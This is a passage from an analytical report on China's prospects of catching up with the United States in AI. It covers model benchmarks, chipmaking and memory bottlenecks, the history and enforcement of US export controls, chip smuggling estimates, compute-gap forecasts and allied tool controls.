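Experienced engineers can bring knowledge that isn't written down, such as why a machine keeps failing. In 2017, SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, hired Liang Mong-song, who had worked on advanced chips at TSMC and Samsung, and he helped it move to more advanced manufacturing. The leading country can respond with higher pay and easier immigration. In AI, American labs already attract many engineers from China, so recruitment may help the leading country more than the one that is behind.

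### Chinese models at the end of 2026

Opinion about China's chances changed repeatedly during 2026. In January, people from Alibaba, Tencent and Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) said China had only a slim chance of catching up, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026). They blamed chip shortages, though one analyst thought they were lobbying their government to let them buy Nvidia's chips. By July, Kimi K3 seemed to have almost closed the gap.

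By 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten on the Artificial Analysis index, which combines several tests. Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) reported that the best, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. In January the gap was 4 points. Part of the increase came from changes to the index, which now gives more weight to unpublished questions and complex tasks. But the gap also grew from 12 points to 18 in little more than a month, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1.

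If American models kept improving at that rate, 18 points would be only about three months of progress. But one burst of releases is a poor guide to the usual pace, and other estimates put China's lag at up to nine months. Some Chinese models had also lost their price advantage. Z.ai's GLM-5.4 scored 42 and cost $5.08 per task, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol scored 57 and cost $1.01.

The gap could grow further if Chinese companies lose access to the chips they rent abroad. The Business Times reports that Moonshot expects the usual six months between its major releases to stretch to a year or more if that happens.

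### Making chips without the best tools

China is much further behind in chipmaking than in AI models. TSMC introduced its 7-nanometre process in 2018 and SMIC followed in 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *US sanctions freeze Huawei's Ascend AI chips on older 7nm process node*. Chinese AI chips still relied on this class of process in 2026.

The main obstacle is lithography, which uses light to print circuits onto discs of silicon called wafers. ASML's most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres. SMIC can't buy these, so it uses older machines that use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. It can still make fine patterns by printing one layer in several steps, but each extra step takes time and adds chances for error.

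China is beginning to make its own DUV machines. A Shanghai company has delivered its first five immersion machines, a more advanced type that puts water between the lens and the wafer, and a factory is testing them for 28-nanometre chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) compares China's output of five machines a year with ASML's 130. Chinese firms are much stronger in the tools that etch wafers and coat them with thin layers of material.

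China's EUV prototype had produced no chips by August 2026. In October the start-up Langdao Silex presented an EUV light source, saying that 90 per cent of the parts were Chinese. The light source produced 15 watts, according to *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026), while factories generally need at least 250. The company promised a commercial version in three to five years. Experts interviewed in *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within a decade. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University, suggested that China publicises prototypes partly to persuade other governments that export controls are pointless.

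Estimates of SMIC's capacity vary widely. In 2025 SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that SMIC could process 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026) cites a Nikkei report that put China's output below 20,000 in February and its target at 100,000 within one to two years. About 15 Chinese AI chip companies compete for SMIC's capacity. Huawei has 43 per cent of it and Cambricon 11 per cent, according to TMTPost's *华为43%，寒武11%*.

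Output also depends on yield, the share of chips that work. SMIC gets substantially fewer good chips from each wafer than TSMC does, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*, though neither company publishes exact figures. Larger chips are more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the yield is e^(−*DA*), where *D* is the number of defects per square centimetre and *A* is the chip's area. With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 26 per cent of chips work if they measure 665 square millimetres, and 45 per cent work if they measure 400. Epoch AI reports that Huawei shrank the two processor pieces in its Ascend 950 from the larger size to the smaller, probably to improve yield.

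Huawei's past output overstates what China can make alone. Huawei planned to produce 600,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026, according to KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026*. But Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* cites a 2025 study that found Huawei held more than 2 million processor pieces made by TSMC. Each 910C needs two of these pieces, and about three-quarters of the chips survive assembly, so the stockpile was enough for about 750,000 chips. In September 2026, Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, said the company could not meet demand even within China, according to SETN's *中國輝達？華為喊AI晶片將提前上市*.

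AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed data to the processor. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* forecast that CXMT, China's leading maker of DRAM, would produce enough HBM in 2026 for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, at most half of Huawei's target. CXMT hoped to start making a newer type, HBM3, by the end of the year. But Downing (2026) reported in *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* that in late November no Chinese company was yet making HBM in volume. Huawei was shipping its own HBM without naming the manufacturer.

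*Huawei claims it has designed its way around HBM* (Peddie, 2026) reports that in December Huawei asked prospective buyers of its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, to supply their own high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Huawei plans to present a new memory design in February 2027, but it would still need a factory to produce the memory.

CXMT has done much better with ordinary memory. TweakTown (2026) cites a forecast that its capacity will grow from 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 to 350,000 by the end of 2026, close to Micron's 375,000. CXMT builds cleanrooms, the dust-free halls where it makes chips, in about 12 months, while most of the industry takes 21 to 24. The city of Hefei provided 80 per cent of the company's first 18 billion yuan in funding and kept supporting it through years of losses, according to Sinolytics' *Chinese memory chips*.

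Even CXMT may soon need EUV machines. ChinaTalk's *How Far Can Chinese HBM Go?* predicts that the company can make one more advanced generation of memory with DUV machines, after which progress without EUV would become extremely difficult.

### Estimating the time to catch up

DeepSeek took four months to produce a model similar to o1, while SMIC took three years to follow TSMC to 7 nanometres. CXMT needed ten years to grow from a new company into one nearly as large as Micron. A country that has fallen behind should therefore estimate its recovery time from the essential capability that takes longest to build.

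As an illustration, suppose a country needs one year to learn the leader's methods, three to develop advanced memory and eight to build its own EUV machine. It can work on all three at once. After that it needs two years to bring a chip factory into full production and one to build a data centre and train a model. The total is

8 + 2 + 1 = 11 years.

Stealing the leader's methods would save no time, because the country would still be waiting for the EUV machine. Developing the machine in five years instead of eight would save three years. If older lithography were good enough, memory would become the slowest input and the total would fall to six years, though the country would need more chips and electricity for the same computing power.

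A country that takes 11 years to match today's best AI will still be behind, because the leader will also have advanced. It can catch up only if it then improves faster than the leader. This is why China can be months behind in models but still many years from making all the necessary hardware itself.

### Getting more from second-best AI

A follower can recover some of its lost income without matching the leader's technology, by using AI more widely. Suppose the leader's AI halves the time a task takes, but the leader's firms use it for only 10 per cent of their work, saving 5 per cent of their working time. If the follower's AI cuts the time a task takes by only 40 per cent, but its firms use it for 20 per cent of their work, they save 8 per cent.

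China is trying to catch up. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes a strategy of publishing models openly and using them quickly across the economy. A government programme called AI Plus promotes AI in factories, hospitals, schools and public services, according to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*.

Widespread use needs chips too, because each answer takes computing power. It also needs affordable models, so the high price of GLM-5.4 is a warning sign. Second-best AI may not be enough to defend a computer network against an attacker with a better model. This route is therefore more promising for a country worried about its income than for one worried about an attack.

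### A checklist for recovery

A government can judge its chances of reversing a loss by checking how many of five conditions it meets. It needs all five to rebuild a complete AI industry, but it may be able to protect its income with fewer.

1. **Time before the leader uses its lead.** The follower must recover before the leader can turn its advantage into lasting control. If recovery takes 11 years and the leader needs only five, the follower needs another way to hold it back. RAND's simulations also found that acting earlier worked better.

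2. **Access to knowledge.** The follower needs research, products, experts or models to learn from. China still has many of these, but American companies are publishing less and making distillation harder.

3. **An industrial base.** It needs engineers, electricity, factories and suppliers. China has more of these than almost any other country but lacks advanced lithography and enough HBM. Most small countries would have to rely on a partner.

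4. **Money.** Someone has to pay for factories that may lose money for years. Brookings reports that Alibaba alone plans to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. A smaller country could more easily afford to adapt open-weight models than to build chip plants.

5. **Freedom from attack.** Chip factories and data centres are large, fixed and easy to find. China's nuclear weapons make an open attack very dangerous, but they may not deter secret sabotage. A country without such weapons may need an ally's protection.

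China comes closest to meeting the conditions on money and protection from open attack. It is weakest in the specialised part of its industrial base. Whether it has enough time depends mostly on how quickly AI improves and what the United States does with its lead.

### If AI does the research

Automating research could make knowledge harder to copy. Writing about spying, Kokotajlo argues that no human researcher would know the important secrets once AI did the research. This applies to recruitment too, because a follower would have fewer experts to hire.

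This change has started, though people still supervise the work. Huxiu reports that the share of Anthropic's research and development led by its Claude models has risen from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent. The remaining researchers know a great deal that a rival could use. A leader could close this route almost completely only if AI did nearly all the work and the company shared little of it even with its own staff.

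The main reply, as Davidson noted, is that companies want to sell what they make, and selling it helps rivals copy it. If two American companies offer similar services, a customer refused by one can go to the other. Suppliers have some power too. ASML could demand a share of the profits from any improvements AI made to its machines, or offer its help to a rival.

A leader could limit how much its sales help followers catch up by selling only its older models. It might also forbid customers from using its AI to copy its technology. Both measures would be easier for a single company with government support than for several competing ones. Sales are therefore most likely to help followers when competition pushes companies to release their best models quickly.

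Automation would also make theft more valuable. A follower that stole a model capable of doing research would get the results of past work and could also use the model to do new research. It would then need enough chips to run many copies of the model, and China would still have trouble making them.

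## Using export controls to hold a lead

A leading country can use export controls to try to keep a follower short of chips. These rules forbid sales of goods, software or services to named countries or firms, or require a licence for them. The United States has used export controls against China's AI industry since October 2022. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which issues the rules, aims to limit both the advanced chips China can buy and those it can make.

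### How the controls work

BIS decides which chips to restrict mainly by their total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H200 can do about 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about

990 × 16 ≈ 15,800

Sellers need a licence from the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to send China any data-centre chip with a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. BIS also restricts some weaker chips that pack a lot of performance into a small area, because a buyer could join several of them to do the work of one stronger chip.

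The controls on chipmaking tools target a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that only one or very few suppliers can perform. They cover machines for making advanced memory and processors of roughly the 14-nanometre generation or better. A Chinese AI company that can't buy Nvidia's chips can turn to Huawei, but a Chinese chip factory has no similar substitute for the best machines.

Many of these goods never pass through the United States. TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, for example. The foreign direct product rule extends American law to certain goods made abroad with American technology, software or equipment. Nearly every advanced chip factory uses some American machines, so the rule lets the United States restrict chip sales between foreign companies.

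BIS also keeps an Entity List of firms and other organisations. Anyone sending American goods to a listed firm needs a licence, and for some firms the requirement extends to foreign goods. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips* describes a case in which foreign chip factories needed a licence to deliver chips to two Chinese chip developers and their subsidiaries.

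How strict an export control is depends on how officials treat licence applications. Under a "presumption of denial" they normally refuse, while under case-by-case review they may approve a sale and attach conditions. A government can therefore loosen a control a great deal without changing which goods it covers.

### From the first rule to the H200

The October 2022 rule covered AI chips, computers containing them and some chipmaking tools, according to BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023). It covered AI chips only if they could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its best chips but had slower connections to other chips. DeepSeek trained the model underlying R1 on H800s.

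BIS dropped the connection test a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). It also began to require licences for sales to companies with headquarters in China, wherever they wanted to use the chips. Nvidia then designed the H20, whose TPP of 2,368 was just below 2,400, another of the new thresholds.

In December 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its export controls to high-bandwidth memory and more chipmaking tools, and issued two new foreign direct product rules. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs, in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*, says the aim was to delay China's development of advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry. Friedman and O'Casey (2024), in *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, report that BIS added 140 more entities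 to its Entity List at the same time.

The controls also had a gap at chip factories, since Huawei had obtained its stock of TSMC-made processor dies through another company. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (January 2025) required factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced processor was a restricted AI chip unless they had good evidence that it wasn't.

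The Biden administration's last major rule, the AI Diffusion Rule, went much further. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with exceptions for trusted countries and customers, and would also have controlled the weights of some AI models. Companies and allied governments objected. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

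President Trump also loosened the controls on China itself. His administration stopped sales of the H20 in April 2025 and allowed them again in July. In December he decided to let Nvidia sell China the H200, with the US government taking 25 per cent of the proceeds. The H200 has almost seven times the TPP of the H20.

BIS put this decision into effect in January 2026 with *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Under the rule's conditions, shipments of a chip to China can't exceed half the number shipped to American customers. Sellers must show that the exports won't leave American buyers short, and the Chinese recipients must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely.

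China's government then held up the imports. By July the United States had licensed Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and the telecoms company ZTE to buy H200s, according to *US gov't allows Chinese telecom giant ZTE to purchase Nvidia H200* (Ferreira, 2026). Deliveries were still negligible (Li, 2026, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). The first chips reached ByteDance and Tencent in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) put each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips. Most of these had to stay outside the mainland, in Hong Kong, which did not have the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*.

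### The rule on rented computing power

Chinese companies can rent chips abroad instead of importing them. Large data centres in Malaysia became an important source of Nvidia computing power for China's leading AI companies, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised by Parekh (2026) in *Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen*. Parekh argues that the US government had mostly chosen this system. American rules restricted sales to Chinese companies and their foreign subsidiaries, but a Malaysian company could buy the chips and rent them out.

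In November 2026 BIS restricted such arrangements in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim final rule (RIN 0694-AK50). The rule follows an executive order in using "super intelligence" for what earlier rules called artificial intelligence. BIS disclosed in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release.

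A company now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any overseas data centre that it knows will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), explains that the threshold is a combined TPP of 12 million. That is equivalent to

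12,000,000 / 15,800 ≈ 760 H200s

DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, which each have about the same TPP, so the threshold is a little over a third of that cluster.

Data centres that work together over a network count as one. But a Chinese company might be able to rent 750 H200s in each of 20 unconnected data centres, giving it 15,000 in all. It could use them to serve customers or run separate experiments, though it would struggle to train one large model across them.

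The rule also covers chips already abroad. A data centre that was renting out significant compute to Chinese companies before 19 November has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. BIS will review applications case by case, so it could let much of this business continue. The rule exempts recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops and social media, although the same chips can often train other kinds of AI.

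Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for advanced chips because BIS considers these countries likely places for diversion to unauthorised users. American companies operating there are exempt if the seller reports the shipments. BIS warned that countries tolerating evasion could face restrictions on their exports to the United States. The contest between the two leading powers therefore limits the five countries' own companies, which now need American permission to build large data centres.

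### How chips get through

The most detailed public evidence of smuggling comes from *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis by the chip research company SemiAnalysis. It estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. It also notes that China records 75 times as much server trade from Taiwan as Taiwan records shipping to China.

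The mismatch doesn't prove smuggling. China records where a server was made and Taiwan records where it went first, so a legal server that travels through Malaysia produces the same mismatch. The prices are better evidence, because servers reaching China from Malaysia and Indonesia cost an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which is what a server full of advanced AI chips costs and far more than an ordinary one.

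Nanos and colleagues put the value of this trade in 2026 at about $11 billion or more. At $400,000 for an eight-chip server, $11 billion would buy 27,500 servers, or 220,000 chips. The estimate of 1.5 gigawatts would require 750,000 to 1 million chips, if each uses 1.5 to 2 kilowatts including cooling. The public trade figures for 2026 could therefore account for less than a third of the estimate, and the rest depends on earlier years and on private data that outsiders can't check.

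Some routes remain legal. Nanos and colleagues note that Chinese companies may build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The November rule covers exports and transfers in other countries, so it doesn't apply to chips that never leave America.

A listed company may also be able to buy through a subsidiary that isn't on the list. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule to cover such affiliates, but suspended it that November, during a trade truce with China. *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension until 10 January 2027.

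Enforcement can also be slow, as it was with Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company that supplied American computing power to Chinese customers. AiSeek's automated news digest *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026) dates the Commerce Department's inquiry to 2024 and an inspection of the company to June 2025. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* cites reports that Commerce paused the inquiry after Nvidia's chief lawyer contacted BIS, and that the department delayed blacklisting Megaspeed for months.

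BIS finally added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List on 23 November 2026. A scandal over a relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a Megaspeed executive had already drawn attention to the case. BIS cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not say that any had occurred, Bot Mutiny noted in *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). Megaspeed has denied wrongdoing, according to *US blacklists Megaspeed, targeting firm central to Nvidia crisis* (2026). The Justice Department was still conducting a criminal investigation in mid-November, EconoTimes reported in *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist* (2026).

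The Megaspeed case shows that an inquiry can take two years, long enough for Nvidia to release a new generation of chips. A penalty that comes so late may do little about computing power a follower has already used. The case doesn't establish that Megaspeed smuggled chips.

Stricter rules can have an effect sooner. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that after the November rule Nvidia told its manufacturers to stop sending AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. Data-centre operators with Chinese tenants were reportedly trying to sell their chips, and banks had paused loans for related projects.

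### Two forecasts of the compute gap

In a December 2026 analysis for Rhodium Group, a research company that studies China, Reva Goujon and Ben Reynolds estimated how two American policies would change the compute gap. They compared the total compute installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese firms, including what those firms rent abroad.

Goujon and Reynolds considered a transactional and a robust American policy, each with a weak and a strong expansion of Chinese chip production. Under the transactional policy, Trump makes deals with China and lets Chinese companies rent American chips through the largest American cloud providers. Under the robust policy, the administration and Congress restrict remote access to the chips, stop smuggling and withdraw the H200 licences. Both policies require the government to close unregulated routes to the chips, since Chinese companies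 could otherwise ignore its terms.

| Policy | US compute relative to China's, 2027 | 2030, weak Chinese production | 2030, strong Chinese production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 times | 5 times | 3 times |
| Robust enforcement | 12 times | 17 times | 5 times |

Robust enforcement doubles the gap in 2027, from 6 times to 12 times. Chinese factories can't respond much by then, so the policy matters more than their production. By 2030, production matters at least as much as the policy. If production is strong, the gap under robust enforcement is only 5 times, no larger than under the transactional policy with weak production.

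These figures help test the objection that controls speed up China's chip industry. The worst case for controls is that strict enforcement causes strong Chinese production, while a transactional policy would have kept it weak. The American compute lead would then be 5 times in 2030 under either policy, but in 2027 it would be 12 times under strict enforcement instead of 7. On Rhodium's numbers, strict controls would never leave the United States with a smaller compute lead by 2030. In this worst case, though, they would leave China with a much stronger chip industry after that, and American companies would have lost sales.

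Rhodium thinks the most likely outcome is that the United States commits to neither policy, because it fears Chinese retaliation and the influences on Trump keep changing. China would then keep building its own industry, while the United States would get less benefit from its controls.

### What a compute gap means for AI models

The United States' lead over China is much smaller in AI models than in compute. If American compute doubled every year, a 7-fold gap would put China 2.8 years behind in compute, and a 12-fold gap would put it 3.6 years behind. China's best models in 2026 were only about four to nine months behind America's.

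Tadepalli's model, in which progress depends on research labour and research compute, gives a rough idea of what a change in the ratio might do. The table assumes that both countries have equal research labour, put the same share of their compute into research and can't copy each other.

| US compute relative to China's | China's pace relative to America's | Months added to China's lag each year |
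|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 61% | 4.7 |
| 5 times | 48% | 6.2 |
| 7 times | 42% | 7.0 |
| 12 times | 33% | 8.1 |
| 17 times | 28% | 8.6 |

In this model, widening the compute gap from 7 to 12 times adds only about one month to China's lag each year. Most of the harm to China comes from already having several times less compute, and copying has so far offset much of that harm. Someone who expects tighter controls to stop Chinese progress would need evidence that compute matters much more than it does in this model.

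The compute gap could matter more if AI did nearly all the research, because a country's research labour would then depend on how many copies of its AI it could run, which also takes compute. In the extreme case, progress would be directly proportional to compute. While the United States made a year's progress, China would make 1.7 months' worth if the United States had 7 times as much compute, and one month's worth if it had 12 times as much.

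China could also concentrate its chips to train one very capable model, despite a large gap in total compute. Suppose the United States has 12 units of compute, divided equally among five companies, and China has one unit. If each American company uses a fifth of its share to train its best model, that model takes 0.48 units, so China could match it by using 48 per cent of its compute. China would have less left for experiments and customers, and its government would have to make rival companies share their chips.

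### The argument for buying time

Anthropic and others who favour tight controls argue that the United States has a limited time to use its lead in compute. In Rhodium's summary of their view, recursive self-improvement may be only months away, and any delay in tightening controls could let China catch up before then. If AI began to build its own successors in 2027, the US lead that year would matter far more than how many chips China could make in 2030.

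Controls on compute also limit what a follower can gain from stolen or open-weight models, because it still needs chips to run them. Unlike efficient training methods, which spread quickly, each chip can only be in one data centre at a time.

Anthropic adds that a lead could make AI safer. It supports limits on how fast companies develop the most powerful models, but argues that the United States can accept them only if export controls also slow China. A country nine months ahead could test a dangerous model for up to nine months before its rival caught up, rather than the four months that a four-month lead would allow. This benefit depends on the leader using the time for safety, which export controls can't ensure.

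The argument depends on timing. If self-improvement is gradual or doesn't arrive until the late 2030s, the United States will have used up its strongest controls too early. RAND's simulations of "denial" can't resolve this, because they tested a follower restricting a leader rather than a leader restricting a follower. Anthropic has a commercial interest in keeping chips from its Chinese competitors, just as Nvidia has one in selling to them.

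### The self-reliance objection

Huang and other critics expect AI to improve more gradually. They argue that controls push Chinese companies to buy chips at home, which gives Chinese chipmakers the money and experience to improve. Software strengthens this effect. Programmers who write for Nvidia's chips find it hard to switch, but once they have rewritten their programs for Huawei's, they have less reason to switch back. If China had kept buying American chips, the United States could have threatened to cut it off in a crisis.

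In *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Wessner (2026) argues that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership. He would keep targeted restrictions and combine them with sustained investment in American innovation. On this view, a delay is worth more if the leader uses it to improve its own technology.

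The H200 sales partly test the leverage argument, and they don't support it well. The United States offered China a powerful chip, and China's government blocked most of the deliveries for more than half a year. By August, according to James, Chinese chips were already taking over the market. China evidently wants its own chip industry even when it can buy American products. But it made that choice after three years of American controls, which may have convinced it that it could not rely on Nvidia. Loosening the controls later may not restore its trust.

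American sales reduce demand for Chinese chips only when China can make enough to satisfy most of its customers. If Chinese companies want 300,000 chips, Chinese factories can make only 100,000, and Nvidia sells them another 100,000, then China has 200,000 chips and its factories still sell everything they make. In 2026 Huawei could not meet demand even within China, so selling more American chips there would probably have done more to increase China's compute than to slow Huawei down.

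Huawei might still charge less or invest less if it expected Nvidia to return. The objection will also grow stronger as Chinese production rises, because imports will take customers from Chinese factories. It applies much more to chips than to chipmaking tools, because banning chips gives Chinese manufacturers more customers, while banning tools limits how many chips they can make. A government could therefore allow some chip sales while restricting tools more tightly, without contradicting itself. But China can retaliate by withholding minerals, and the tool controls need the cooperation of allies.

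### How to tell whether a control is working

The lag between the best American and Chinese models is a poor test by itself of whether the controls work. China's lag could shrink because of distillation even while controls kept it short of chips, or grow because American labs made a discovery. The evidence in the table is closer to what the controls are meant to change.

| Evidence | Sign that controls are working | Sign that they are backfiring |
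|---|---|---|
| Price of restricted chips in China | Much higher than elsewhere | Falls because Chinese chips are good substitutes |
| Chinese chip production | Factories miss targets for lack of tools or memory | Output and yields rise faster than they would have without controls |
| Chinese AI companies | They delay models or turn away customers for lack of compute | They train equally good models on Chinese chips |
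| Buyers outside China | They keep choosing American chips | They choose Chinese ones when both are available |
| American chipmakers | They keep investing despite lost sales | They cut research because of lost sales |

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Chinese companies complained of chip shortages, and Moonshot expected slower releases if it lost the chips it rented abroad. But Meituan trained a popular model entirely on Chinese chips. None of this shows what would have happened without the controls.

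Rising Chinese output isn't enough to show that controls have backfired, since China was subsidising its chip industry long before the 2022 controls. A better test would compare similar kinds of chipmaking machine. If Chinese toolmakers gained customers much faster for the kinds the United States restricted than for the kinds it still let China buy, the restrictions probably caused some of the difference.

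The remote-access rule is a quicker test, because existing data centres have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. If it works, Chinese companies should lose rented compute within months, and renting restricted chips inside China should become more expensive. If neither happens, BIS has probably granted many licences, or the companies have moved to American data centres or smaller ones abroad.

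## Using alliances to hold a lead or share in one

Nvidia, an American company, designs AI chips that a Taiwanese factory makes with Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. The chips are usually paired with Korean memory. The United States can keep them from China only while several other governments cooperate, and those governments have to decide how far to depend on the United States.

### Who controls which step

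The shares below are approximate and mostly date from 2024 and 2025.

| Country | What it supplies | Share of the world market | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Lithography machines (ASML) | All EUV machines | American light sources, German mirrors and lasers |
| Taiwan | Chip manufacturing (TSMC) | 70% of chips made for other companies | Dutch, American and Japanese machines |
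| Japan | Light-sensitive chemicals, silicon wafers, machines | 90% of the chemicals, half of the wafers | Foreign chipmakers to buy them |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory | 80% | Foreign machines and materials |
| United States | Chip designs, design software, machines | Most AI chip designs, three-quarters of the software | Taiwanese factories, Korean memory |
| China | Refined rare earths | 90% | Advanced machines and chips |

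TSMC's share is higher for the most advanced chips. Späth (2026) puts it at 92 per cent in *The Great AI Game*, a paper for the Austrian Institute for International Affairs, based partly on 2021 data. China has about half of the world's known rare earth reserves. Späth puts its share of deposits at about 70 per cent, which is closer to its share of mining. China's dominance in refining matters more, because ore mined elsewhere is often processed there.

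Rebuilding the whole chip supply chain in one country would mean copying hundreds of specialised suppliers. Späth thinks only the United States and China have a realistic chance of doing this, however much other countries spend. The United States offered TSMC up to $6.6 billion to build factories in Arizona, yet TSMC keeps its newest processes in Taiwan. Many Taiwanese see this as a "silicon shield" that helps deter a Chinese invasion because the world needs their chips.

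Blocking a rival is easier than replacing the supply chain, because a factory that lacks one essential machine can't run. The Netherlands could stop sales of EUV machines by itself. But most other tools have a second supplier in another country. For example, Lam Research in California and Tokyo Electron in Japan both make etching machines. If only the United States bans sales, the American company loses the order and a Chinese factory can still buy from Japan.

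A ban that depends on several governments can be unreliable even if each government is fairly reliable. Suppose a ban works only while three governments all enforce it, and each has a 95 per cent chance of continuing in any year. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all three will still be enforcing it after five years is 0.95^15, or about 46 per cent.

### What CoCom could and could not do

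From 1949 to 1994, Western governments coordinated their export controls on the Soviet bloc through CoCom, a committee in Paris that grew to 17 members. They agreed on lists of restricted goods, and any member could veto another's request for an exception. But CoCom was not based on a treaty and could not punish anyone. Each government enforced the lists under its own laws.

The United States had unusual leverage at first because Western Europe needed its aid. A 1951 law threatened to cut off aid to countries that sold restricted goods, but the threat lost force as Europe recovered. In 1957 Britain abandoned the committee's extra restrictions on trade with China, and other members followed.

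A bigger quarrel came in 1982, when President Ronald Reagan tried to stop European companies that used American technology from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France and other allies told their companies to honour the contracts, and Reagan lifted the ban within five months.

CoCom could also fail to enforce a rule that every member government supported. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union four large milling machines for about $17 million, and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied the controllers. The machines could shape submarine propellers precisely enough to make them quieter. The sellers described the machines on export forms as simpler models. An employee of a trading company involved in the deal reported it to CoCom in 1985, but the Japanese government at first accepted Toshiba Machine's denials.

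When the affair became public in 1987, members of Congress smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol. Japan tightened its laws, and Congress later barred imports from Toshiba Machine for three years. It is harder to establish how much damage was done, because Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived, and Americans spying for Moscow had already revealed how easily the US Navy could hear them.

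CoCom closed in 1994, when its members no longer agreed on which countries to restrict. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and gives no member a veto over another's sales. The United States therefore had no similar body through which to restrict sales to China and had to negotiate with each supplier.

### Dutch and Japanese chip-tool controls

The Dutch government has kept ASML from selling EUV machines to China since 2019, after American pressure. When the United States restricted a wider range of tools in October 2022, Dutch and Japanese companies could still sell many similar machines. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. Japan began requiring export licences for 23 types of equipment that July, and the Netherlands did the same for ASML's more advanced DUV machines in September. The Dutch added two older models a year later.

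China used the delay to stock up on chipmaking machines. Its share of ASML's machine sales rose from 14 per cent in 2022 to nearly half in early 2024. An alliance that takes a year to agree can therefore give a follower time to buy machines that will make chips for many years.

The United States can also press allies through the parts they buy. American export controls normally cover a foreign product only if enough of its value comes from American parts. For some chip tools, the United States has cut that threshold to zero, so one American component is enough. Because Japan and the Netherlands had controls of their own, the United States exempted them in December 2024 from its newest rule on foreign-made tools, which gave them more say over their own exports.

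### Congress and the MATCH Act

Many in Congress want allies to go further. A Republican and a Democratic senator introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026. It calls on allies to stop selling or servicing chipmaking equipment in China and other countries the United States considers adversaries, according to ABC News' *Dutch minister heads to Washington in last-ditch bid to halt ban* (2026). The Dutch already block exports of ASML's most advanced machines, so the bill targets older ones. A ban on servicing could hurt Chinese factories sooner than a ban on sales, since machines already in use need maintenance.

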